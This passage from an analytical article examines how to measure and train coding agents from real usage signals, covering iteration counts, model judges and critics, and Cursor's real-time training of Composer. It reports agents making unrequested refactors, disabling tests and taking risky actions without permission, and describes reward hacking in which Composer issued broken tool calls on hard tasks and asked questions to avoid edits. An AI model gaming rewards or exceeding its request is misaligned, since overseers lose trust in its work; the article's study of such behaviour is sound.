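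The agent first wrote a detailed specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 cycles, making about 85 corrections. It then wrote the new code and compared that with the finished specification in 17 further cycles. Abenhaïm's rule was to stop after two consecutive cycles in which the agent found nothing to correct. These are the numbers of corrections it made to the code:

| Verification cycles | Corrections in each cycle | Total |
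|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10, 12, 9, 21, 2 | 54 |
| 6–10 | 7, 8, 13, 6, 3 | 37 |
| 11–15 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 25 |
| 16–17 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent made 116 corrections in these cycles, 85 of them after the third cycle. Stopping at the fifth, when it found only two problems, would have been premature. Some later corrections may have repaired faults that earlier ones introduced, so 85 isn't necessarily the number of faults present after cycle three.

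Abenhaïm reports no bugs in the first test or in about thirty later sessions. The operation took three days and cost $2,430. But this is one case with no comparison group, and Abenhaïm's company makes the agent. Two clean cycles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model did all the checking and could have missed the same fault twice. Still, the case shows that a team can plan for many iterations and use them to find real problems, and a target of one to three iterations would discourage that.

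Other iterations come from faults in the harness. In February 2026, Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* described one in the search tool of Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services. The agent would search for `*.py` to find every Python file in the project, but the tool required `**/*.py` to look inside subfolders, so the search often returned nothing. The tool reported no error, and the agent concluded that the files didn't exist.

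More than a quarter of these searches failed, and the agent spent about five extra turns recovering each time. Kiro's developers added one line to the tool's description, which cut the share of incorrect search patterns from 26.10% to 0.30%. The fault had affected about 23% of sessions, so it had added at least 0.23 × 5 ≈ 1.2 turns to the average session. A team that tracked only the average would have seen an apparent improvement of that size in the agent, even though the model had not changed.

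Kiro found a second fault in 18% of sessions. The agent often tried to change folders with the `cd` command before running another command, but the tool rejected `cd`. Each attempt used an average of 2.7 turns. The developers changed the harness to convert the command automatically instead of repeating the rule to the model more forcefully. Pass rates alone would not have revealed either fault, because most of the affected tasks could still succeed.

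### When a long run is a warning

Long runs can still signal trouble, especially when the agent keeps working after a mistake it doesn't understand. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. For each failed run, they identified the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full record.

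Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. By around step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of failure came at around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without a message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place and discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to commit the work.

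After the point of no return, the agent stopped quickly in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, it mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and in 15%, it kept repeating the same approach. These two behaviours accounted for 68% of the steps wasted after that point. Such steps are worth reducing, but Zhao and colleagues could identify them only because they knew how each run had ended.

Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. A successful recovery took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for a failed attempt. The number of steps since an error is therefore more informative than the run's total length. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery, but a cap of 5 steps could cut off up to half of the recoveries that would have succeeded. The models were fairly old, with pass rates between 19% and 45%. Newer ones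 may recover from different mistakes or take a different number of steps.

An agent can also damage a correct patch by continuing to revise it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, gave a small model 30 short Python functions to repair and made it revise each one three times, even if it had already succeeded. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and six kinds of feedback. When the model saw detailed results from tests of its current code, the outcomes were:

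| After revision | Currently correct | Correct at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

These percentages come from 150 attempts with this kind of feedback. After the first revision, 123 were correct and 27 were wrong. The second revision repaired 4 of the wrong ones but broke 26 of the correct ones, which left 101 correct. A team that recorded only whether the agent ever found a solution would have concluded that the second revision helped.

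Gao and colleagues give a formula for when another revision is worthwhile. Let q be the share of patches that are currently correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong patch, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in the share of correct patches is

(1 − q) × α − q × β

This is positive only if q is below α ÷ (α + β). In the second revision, α was 4/27, or about 15%, and β was 26/123, or about 21%. Another revision would therefore have helped on average only if fewer than about 41% of the patches were already correct, but 82% were.

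Gao and colleagues don't conclude that more revisions are generally harmful. When the model learned only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct patches was 70.0% after the first and second revisions and 72.0% after the third. The experiment also forced the model to continue, whereas a normal agent can stop. In a later test, the harness saved the last version that had passed its checks. Without this safeguard, 13 of the 135 programs that started out correct became incorrect. With it, none did, but the number of successful repairs among 135 programs that started out wrong fell from 100 to 93.

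The risk of damaging a good patch may not depend much on run length. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that agents corrupted nearly correct fixes at a rate of about 10–11% in both short and long runs. Confused, repetitive editing was more common in long runs, but the agents may have run longer because they were confused.

### More commits and more fixes

After a merge, a high iteration count can indicate which changes need attention. Among agents' merged pull requests in the same repository, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that those with ten times the commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix. With that increase in odds, a 4.5% chance of needing a fix would become about 22%. Tenfold differences are unusual, since most pull requests by agents have only a few commits. By the study's formula, going from one commit to three would raise the same 4.5% to about 7.5%.

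Task difficulty may explain part of this association. Suppose the agent makes eight commits to fix a timing bug in the payment code and one to fix a spelling mistake in a menu. The payment change is more likely to contain a hidden fault because the problem is harder. Combining the eight commits into one would leave any such fault in place.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes within repositories and adjusted for the number of files, but this doesn't remove differences in difficulty. Fixing a timing bug in one file can be much harder than renaming a function in thirty. Unclear requests could also lead to more commits and more later fixes. When the researchers pooled all repositories, changes with and without a later fix had nearly the same distribution of commit counts, perhaps because projects differ in how often people commit.

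The count can still help a team decide which changes to review more carefully, because a good predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Using it as a loss signal is riskier, because an agent that learns to make fewer, larger commits will lower the count without writing better code, and the team may lose a useful warning.

### Making fair comparisons

The most reliable way to compare two agents' iteration counts is to give both the same tasks and starting code. The team can then subtract one agent's count from the other's on each task and average the differences. It should run each agent several times on each task, because Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

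When two agents solve different tasks, the team should compare iterations on the tasks both solved and report success rates on the whole set. The tasks neither solved can also show how many iterations or tokens each agent uses without success. In Bai and colleagues' data, all eight models solved the same 230 tasks and failed the same 100. GPT-5 used fewer than 500,000 extra tokens per task on the shared failures compared with the shared successes, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra.

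A team that can't do its work twice can assign incoming tasks to agents at random, so that neither gets harder work on average. If developers need to choose the agent themselves, the team can instead stratify, sorting tasks into groups by difficulty and comparing agents within each group. It can then calculate an adjusted average with the formula above.

Someone has to rate each task's difficulty before the agent starts, and human ratings are only a rough guide. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long a task would take with the number of tokens agents used. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Tasks that people expect to be quick can also be hard for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks with small, single-file solutions that none of the 19 agents solved, although human raters had estimated under an hour for each.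 Stratifying by such ratings will therefore reduce the bias but not remove it.

Automatic estimates may help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap preliminary test can predict the token cost of a new task. Bai and colleagues had less success asking agents to predict their own token use. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models tended to underestimate. The team should use the same estimate for both agents, whatever method it chooses. If each agent rates its own tasks, an inefficient agent may correctly predict that it will need many iterations, and its easy tasks would then be classified as hard.

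For the same reason, a team should not infer a task's difficulty from its iteration count. Suppose Agent A from the earlier example wastes 12 iterations on each of 10 of its 80 easy tasks and averages 1.7 on the other 70. Its true average on easy tasks is still 3. But if the team classifies every task with more than 10 iterations as hard, those 10 tasks move into the hard group. A's average on "easy" tasks then becomes 1.7, which looks better than B's 2.0 only because the classification hides the wasted iterations that the team wanted to find.

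Defining task difficulty by token use would distort comparisons between models. Kimi-K2 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks, so it would appear to have received harder ones.

The team might look for wasted work more directly by counting how often the agent repeats a tool call and gets the same error without having changed anything relevant in between. This leaves out planned checks and most productive search. It doesn't require a difficulty rating, but the comparison should still use similar tasks because hard tasks give an agent more opportunities to repeat itself.

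The count needs exceptions for reasonable retries, such as rerunning a suspected flaky test, and it can't replace success as a measure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. A retry with corrected input is not an identical failure, but the tool name alone doesn't show the difference. The count would also miss Kiro's search fault, because the tool reported success and the agent then tried something else. Finding less obvious loops requires a program or model that reads the session.

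Finally, a team should report iterations as a cost alongside the share of tasks completed. In the earlier example, this exposes what happens when Agent B gives up:

| | Tasks completed | Iterations per task attempted | Iterations per task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 of 100 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Agent B, finishing hard tasks | 100 of 100 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Agent B, abandoning hard tasks | 40 of 100 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

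Dividing iterations by completed tasks removes most of the apparent improvement, but B's figure still falls slightly, from 6.8 to 6.5, so no single ratio of iterations to tasks can replace the completion rate. A team may still decide that some hard tasks aren't worth 10 iterations each, but it should look at both the ratio and the completion rate first.

### Adjusting intervention and rollback rates

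Hard tasks also give people more reasons to intervene and leave more room for faults that someone later has to roll back. Suppose the two agents, with B again finishing its hard tasks, have these rates:

| Measure | Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Actual mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Interventions per task | B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
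| Changes rolled back | A | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Changes rolled back | B | 1% | 8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

B is better on every kind of task, but on the actual mix of tasks it appears to need 50% more interventions and to have a much higher rollback rate. The same imbalance distorts all three signals, so using three instead of one doesn't protect the team. Their agreement might even make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

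The difficulty ratings must again be made before the run. A long review or many corrections may result from the agent's mistakes, so using either to define a hard task would excuse those mistakes. For rollbacks, the team should also consider how risky the affected part of the product is, since a simple change to the payment code may be more likely to cause a rollback than a difficult change to an internal report.

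These comparisons also need a separate column for abandoned tasks. If B gives up on its 60 hard tasks, it merges only the 40 easy ones, and its rollback rate falls from 5.2% to 1%. An agent could learn to give up on hard tasks in training, and a developer could produce the same drop by no longer giving it hard tasks.

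## Using a model to label sessions

Most sessions leave none of the signals described so far. The developer reads the answer and closes the window without comment, no test covers the change, and nobody reverts it. A language model can still read the session's record and label what the agent did, such as ignoring an instruction or editing files the developer never mentioned.

A team can prompt a general-purpose model to answer a list of questions about each session (a model judge), or train a smaller model to score sessions (a critic). The makers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a judge to help train a critic.

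### How the OpenHands critic learns

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands into 151,837 segments, about four per conversation. A segment begins with a user's message and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. If a developer asks for a fix to the invoice dates and then for a new footer, the conversation has two segments, and a bad footer doesn't count against the date fix.

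To find outcomes, the researchers then searched the output of the agent's commands for commits it had made and matched these to pull requests. They left a segment unlabelled when the match was unclear. They could link only 9,750 segments (6%) to a pull request whose outcome they knew. For 5,349 (4%), they could also calculate code survival to merge. All segments linked to one pull request share its merge label, but each has its own survival score.

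To learn from the other segments, the researchers defined 24 behavioural labels. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, adding unrequested features or taking risky actions without permission. Nine describe the user's reply, including its general mood and whether it asks the agent to undo something. The last two record infrastructure faults. Language models proposed the categories from sample sessions, and experts merged, split and reworded them.

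OpenAI's o3 model assigned the labels. Its input included each segment and the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the code had survived or been merged. It was instructed to flag a problem only with specific evidence and to answer "no" when uncertain.

Finally, the researchers trained a small model with four billion parameters to reproduce o3's labels on every segment and, at the same time, to predict success on the few segments with a known outcome. They hoped that learning to detect skipped tests and repeated failures would let the model learn which sessions go well from fewer outcomes. The trained critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

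### How well it predicts outcomes

Wang and colleagues measured the critic's predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 1 means that the critic ranks every such pair correctly, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| What the critic learned from | AUC for merges | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
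| Benchmark tests only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 labels | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark tests was useless for predicting real outcomes. The researchers conclude that passing tests is different from producing code that people keep. That is plausible, since maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that passed tests, but this critic was also poor at picking attempts that would pass. On SWE-bench tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the attempt it ranked highest out of eight passed 45.6% of the time, while a random choice passed 57.9% of the time. The critic was trained on only 4,238 benchmark runs, so a better-trained one might have predicted real outcomes better.

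The paper also argues that survival is a better training signal than merging, because the critic predicting survival scored 0.69 and the one predicting merging scored 0.58. But the two critics were predicting on different sets of segments, and survival may simply be easier to predict. The scores were also nearly equal without the behavioural labels, which raised the survival critic's score from 0.65 to 0.69 and lowered the merging critic's from 0.64 to 0.58.

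Even the AUC of 0.69 depends on how success is defined. That critic was trained to count a segment as successful only if all its lines survived. The AUC was 0.54 when half the lines were enough, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the surviving share directly. With 1,083 test segments, sampling error alone is about ±0.03.

A team using the critic as a loss signal would care most about the failures it flags. About 54% of the test segments counted as successes. When the best critic predicted success, it was right 60% of the time, and it recognised 87% of the successes. From these figures, it would flag roughly 235 of the 1,083 segments as failures. About 68% of those flags would be right, but it would miss two-thirds of the real failures. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to judge a single session.

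A score that predicts survival can also miss unwanted actions. In the real sessions, segments that o3 labelled as containing unrequested features succeeded 4 percentage points more often than others. For risky actions without permission, the difference was 5 points. Agents may do these things more often in long, productive sessions, or reviewers may let the extra code through. Either way, a team that wants fewer unrequested refactors should track that label separately and not rely on the overall score.

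### Selecting attempts and training data

The critic was more useful for choosing between attempts. On the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, its choice from eight attempts passed 73.8% of the time, 15.9 points above a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the gain was about 4.6 points (77.8% against 73.2%). A team could also save money by accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, which did about as well as ranking all eight and took 1.35 attempts on average.

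A critic trained on survival alone, without the behavioural labels, beat random choice by 7.0 points when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. With the labels, it beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 points for Opus. A critic can therefore be reliable for one model but misleading for its successor, which is a serious problem for a team trying to tell whether the successor is better.

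Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critic could pick useful training data. They fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in three ways and ran each version on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 233 of 500 (46.6%) | |
| Chosen at random | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | −0.4 points |
| Highest critic scores | 239 of 500 (47.8%) | +1.2 points |
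| All lines survived | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | +3.8 points |

The critic's gain is six tasks. If the 500 tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a 46.6% score is

√(0.466 × 0.534 ÷ 500) = 2.2 percentage points

Using the same tasks for every model removes some of this error, but an agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on this benchmark and found standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between repeated runs of the same agent. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a gain of 1.2 points is well within the noise and a gain of 3.8 points is suggestive at best. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, in their analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain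 takes about 36.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that critic-selected sessions make good training data. It gives somewhat better support for selecting by observed survival, which is possible only for the few segments with a survival score.

### Wink: labelling sessions as they happen

Meta labels sessions while the agent is still working, so it can correct the agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) starts from sessions that Meta's engineers had marked with a "Dislike" button. After reading hundreds of these, the researchers settled on three classes of misbehaviour: departing from the request, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly misusing tools. They divided the first class into ignored instructions and unrequested changes, then ran a classifier for each category on about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of normal use.

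| Category | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 15.95% |
| Failed tool calls | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Loops | 5.21% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The classifiers are language model prompts that include examples from real complaints. The researchers required a precision of at least 80% but did not report recall, so the true rate could be well above or below 29.2%. Assuming an overall precision of 80%, the formula that links flags to unwanted actions gives a true rate of 23% if the classifiers catch every unwanted action and 39% if they catch 60%.

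How a label is defined matters as much as how accurately the model applies it. In the OpenHands data, o3 labeled 21.9% of test segments as containing unrequested features, over three times Meta's rate for unrequested changes. The two groups gave their models different definitions and different units to label, so the gap doesn't show that OpenHands makes unrequested changes more often.

Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer ignored instructions than those with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% vs. 18.7%) but more loops (3.6% vs. 2.2%). A team could use these differences to decide which instructions or tools to revise after changing models.

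Wink checks the session at fixed intervals without making the agent wait. If it detects misbehaviour, it adds a note to the conversation, visible to the agent but not to the engineer. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file gets a note to use the copy already in the conversation.

A second model judged whether the agent had recovered, meaning that the agent stopped misbehaving and made progress over the next 15 steps. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one correction and 79.1% of those with several. The researchers checked "tens" of the judgments by hand and found a precision of 85.7%. These rates don't measure how many agents would have recovered without a correction, and Nanda and colleagues mention cases in which the agent had recovered before a late correction arrived.

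Their controlled tests showed much smaller effects. In one, Wink detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks in sessions it only monitored and 15.1% of checks in sessions it also corrected, a relative fall of about a fifth. Wink's own classifier was used to measure the effect of its corrections, so the rate could also have fallen if agents changed how their mistakes looked without fixing them.

The other test split live traffic into two halves for 15 days and measured outcomes that the classifier doesn't decide. With Wink on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These results are the best evidence that the labels identify something real, because acting on the labels reduced human interventions. They don't show whether the code was better, because they don't include failed builds,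 reverts or later fixes.

### Spotify's judge: comparing the change with the request

A model can find many unrequested refactors by comparing what the developer asked for with what the agent changed. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a judge that does this for agents maintaining thousands of software components without direct supervision. The harness formats, builds and tests the code. It then sends the original prompt and the diff to the judge, a language model that can veto the change before the agent opens a pull request.

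Spotify added the judge because some agents refactored code or disabled flaky tests without being asked. Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter of changes, most often because the agent had gone beyond the prompt. The agent corrected its work after half of the vetoes.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so nobody knows how many of the 250 vetoes were justified or how many unrequested changes got through. The same judge also decided which changes counted as "acceptable". A team that uses vetoes as a loss signal should count the first verdict on each change, because the final verdict also depends on the judge's feedback and will improve if the harness allows more attempts.

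The method suits background agents because the whole request is in one prompt. In a conversation, the developer might approve a refactor in a later message, and a judge given only the first message would wrongly veto the refactor. Like a test, the judge misses a harmful command that leaves no trace in the diff.

### AutoLibra: turning comments into metrics

Meta and OpenHands had researchers write their categories, whereas *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from users' comments. TellOnce similarly turns one user's corrections into checks, but AutoLibra combines comments from many sessions into a short list of named metrics.

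A model first splits each comment into separate points, links each point to something the agent did, and marks it as praise or criticism. When one person complained that a web-browsing agent had not selected the iPhone 14 or 15 as asked, the model linked the complaint to the agent's choice of an iPhone 16 Pro Max. A second model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. The iPhone complaint became part of "Element Interaction Accuracy", which covers using the right buttons and menus.

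A model judge then rates new sessions on each metric as good, bad or not applicable. A metric's score is

good sessions ÷ (good sessions + bad sessions)

For a coding agent, comments such as "I only wanted the date function changed" and "why did you rename these files?" might become a metric for whether the agent stays within the request. A small, focused patch that a user praised would be a good example for that metric. In one of the paper's tests, removing the examples reduced the metrics' coverage of human comments by up to 30%.

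Coverage is the share of points in the comments that match one of the judge's ratings, and redundancy is the share of ratings that match no comment. If a comment makes two points and only one of the judge's four ratings matches a point, coverage is 1/2 and redundancy is 3/4. AutoLibra generates lists of metrics of different lengths and picks the least redundant of those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best. Six to ten metrics were usually enough. They covered about 60% of the points in comments on social conversations and 88% in comments on web browsing.

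Low redundancy is a questionable goal for a team looking for unwanted actions. A rating that matches no comment may be irrelevant, or it may identify a problem that the user didn't notice.

Zhu and colleagues asked people to review samples of the models' work. The reviewers fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviour and 92% of the judge's ratings. They saw the model's answer before deciding, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled the sessions themselves. Nobody checked the grouping step directly because it would have taken too long.

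The metrics also helped improve an agent. In a puzzle game, the researchers collected comments on 18 sessions at each of three stages and had a model rewrite the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the resulting metrics. The agent's success rate rose by about 20%, although the researchers had not optimised for it directly, then dipped in the third stage as the agent began to overthink. AutoLibra has not yet been shown to work for agents that edit repositories, where a comment may concern one line in a very long session.

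### Does a model judge only replace one proxy with another?

A model judge predicts from the record whether the responsible people would have approved of an action. Its label is therefore indirect evidence of their approval, like a revert or an interruption. OpenHands' critic is one step further removed because it imitates o3's labels. Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 for this imitation but note that this score measures consistency with o3, not correctness as judged by people.

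The judge's mistakes can also be systematic. Tang and colleagues first used a model to find moments when developers objected. It returned 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. In a sample they read by hand, the model had often flagged behaviour as improper when the developer didn't seem to mind it. In other cases, it had labelled the agent as at fault without having access to the relevant files. The first count therefore reflected the model's standards of conduct as well as the developers' wishes.

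The best reply is that people can check a model's labels. A team can give the same sessions to a model and to developers, then measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when unwanted actions are rare. If 10% of sessions contain one, a model that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human labeller 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

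The model that never flags anything gets (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Published checks suggest that models are most reliable when the question is concrete. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model labelled the purpose of each of the agent's actions on SWE-bench, such as running a test. Its kappa with three human annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Agreement is lower for questions that need more judgment:

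| Question | Model and agreed human answer | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the log show that the problem was resolved? (Tang and colleagues) | 96% | 92% |
| Did the user object? (Baumann and colleagues) | 79% | 94% |
| What caused the problem? (Tang and colleagues) | 72% | 65% |
| How severe was the damage? (Tang and colleagues) | 64% | 71% |

A larger model reached 83% on whether the user had objected, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper one because the model had to read the whole preceding conversation for each message. They also had two people rate the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100, and the agreement between them was only 0.50, where 1 means identical ratings. No model can be shown to measure overall success accurately if people disagree this much about it, so a team would do better to ask the model whether the agent edited a file outside the request.

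Good results with one model or set of labels don't guarantee good results with another. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels with those of the open model GPT-OSS-120B and found kappas of 0.14 for reasoning, 0.22 for planning and 0.43 for retrieving information. The comparison covered only 56 steps from eight sessions, so the exact figures mean little, but a team that skipped the check wouldn't have known that agreement might be low.

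Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of the judge, because people miss things. Suppose the judge flags the invoice function's misreading of 03/04, but the human labeller sees a satisfied developer and marks the session as fine. The disagreement then counts as the judge's mistake. Some of the episodes that Tang and colleagues' second pass threw out may have been unwanted actions that the developer hadn't noticed. To check whether a flag is correct, the team has to show the action to the person responsible for the code and ask whether they would have approved it.

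## What agents learn when a signal is optimised

Comparing a model's labels with developers' opinions shows a team how well the labels describe past sessions, which were recorded before the agent was trained to get good labels. That training changes the agent's behaviour, and the labels may describe the new behaviour much less well.

Suppose developers complain after most of the invoice agent's bad patches and few of its good ones. Silence in the existing logs is then decent evidence of good work. Training that rewards silence will favour good patches, but it may also lead to reward hacking, where the agent learns to avoid complaints by writing patches too long to read or leaving a failed test out of its summary.

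### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For a loss signal, the law can be stated more exactly. Let G(b) be the true rate of unwanted actions when the agent behaves in way b, S(b) the average value of the signal, and e(b) the difference between them:

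S(b) = G(b) + e(b)

If training moves the agent from behaviour b to behaviour b′, the true change is

G(b′) − G(b) = [S(b′) − S(b)] − [e(b′) − e(b)]

The signal is a safe target only if e, the signal minus unwanted actions, stays about the same for every behaviour the agent might learn. If the signal falls by 5 points but e falls by 8, unwanted actions have risen by 3 points.

Noise is random variation that doesn't depend on what the agent does. A test that fails by chance in 5% of runs makes every agent look slightly worse, but good code still scores better than bad code on average. A loophole is a behaviour that lowers the loss without improving the code, such as weakening a failing test. More data reduces the effect of noise, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a loophole and more consistent rewards for using it.

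A team that selects the highest-scoring of several attempts can still overestimate how good that attempt is, because the scores are noisy. If eight equally good attempts get scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 14 points too high. Submitting that attempt does no harm, since the other seven are no better.

### How Cursor trains Composer on its users

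The code editor company Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses customers' reactions as rewards. The company first tried the method on Tab, its autocomplete model.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a user's computer quite well, but simulating the person who directs the agent and reacts to its work is much harder. Real-time training avoids that problem because Composer learns from real users.

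Each cycle starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Software in the editor records their responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights and runs the updated model on tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may get several new versions in a day.

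Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, suggests one reason. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the results. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so a bad reaction could mean either a poor attempt or a hard task. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, points out that real-time training can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model long enough to give feedback.

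Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the post doesn't give the number of users, the starting rates, the margins of error or the length of the test. It also doesn't explain how long an edit must last to count as persisting, how Cursor identifies dissatisfaction, or whether the percentages are relative. If 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to 9.69%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.87%.

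If the change is relative and the starting rate was 10%, each version would need more than 70,000 follow-ups for the difference to be twice its standard error. Cursor probably has enough users for that. A more serious problem is that edits and user responses also feed into Composer's reward, so training should improve measures based on them whether the agent does better work or finds a loophole. Composer found at least two such loopholes.

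### Broken tool calls

A tool call is a structured request to the harness, and it is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist. When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model never received a negative reward for them. As a result, it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, so this example assumes +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. An agent that succeeds with probability p then receives an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

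| Task | Real attempt | Broken call, example discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% chance of success) | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard (20% chance of success) | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On a hard task, a broken tool call is better for the model than a real attempt until Cursor counts the broken call as a failure. If Cursor discards the example instead, it doesn't change the model directly. But each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely and shifts probability to other actions, including broken calls, which are never penalised.

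With these rewards, a broken call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the attempt's chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, which makes a real attempt the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

The old rule could also have made the results look better. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, an agent that attempts them all might complete 55% and earn an average of 0.1. If it instead ends every hard task with a broken call, it completes only 45%, but its average over the remaining examples rises to 0.8. Agent B's iteration count improved in the same way when it abandoned its hard tasks.

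### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This habit is harder to fix than broken calls because a question is sometimes the right response, such as when an agent doesn't know whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March.

Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1 and one that the user rejects earns −1:

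| Request | Edit now | Ask, at no cost | Ask, at a cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy (90% chance of success) | +0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Clear but difficult (40%) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Ambiguous (20%) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

If there is no penalty for asking questions, the agent edits only in response to the easy request. With a penalty of 0.4, it also attempts the difficult request but still asks about the ambiguous one. With a penalty of 1, editing would be better than asking in all three cases, so the agent would guess at dates again.

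Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, so editing rates would have dropped steeply if nobody had acted. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. The post doesn't describe the change, and the penalty of 0.4 is only an illustration. A team could also withhold the reward until the user has answered and the agent has made its edit, so that a useful question is rewarded through a better result.

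This loophole can improve both quality measures in Cursor's A/B test. If the three kinds of request are equally common, an agent that always edits will see 50% of its edits persist. If it edits only for the easy requests, 90% will persist, but it will edit for only a third of requests. Users may also send fewer angry replies to a polite question than to a bad patch. This doesn't show that Composer 1.5's gains arose this way, but they would be more convincing if Cursor had also reported the editing rate.

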